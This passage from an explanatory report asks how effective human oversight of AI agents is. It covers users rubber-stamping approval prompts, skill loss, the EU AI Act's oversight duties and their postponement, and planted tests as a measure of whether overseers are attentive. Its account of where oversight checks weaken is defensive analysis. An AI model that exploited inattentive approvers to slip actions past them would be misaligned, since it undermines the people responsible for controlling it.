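Nobody seems to have published figures on how carefully people answer these rare prompts. Users do reject plans far more often than single actions, and people supervising Operator almost always examined its occasional requests for confirmation, but those users had been following the work. Someone who returns to an agent after seven hours has to work out what it has been doing before they can judge its proposed next step. That would probably take much longer than the 39 seconds Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed for a short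 task.

Loss of skill is harder to assess, because a user who clicks through 200 prompts a day isn't practising much either. Removing the prompts may therefore do little harm to experienced developers, but more to beginners if they never learn which commands are dangerous. Occasional practice with feedback might serve both groups better than constant prompts, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study found more hidden defects after learning how they had done.

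### The duty of human oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used for hiring and credit decisions. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. They must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much.

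These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that fixes software bugs or orders groceries usually would not.

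Nothing in that list of abilities requires a person to approve every action. A company could probably let software review the routine steps if a person could still follow the work, stop it and reverse its results. Software alone would not meet the duty, however low its error rate. Approval prompts might not meet it either, because a person who approves hundreds of them without reading is relying on the system too much. The share of planted tests that a person catches would be better evidence of effective oversight than a log of approvals.
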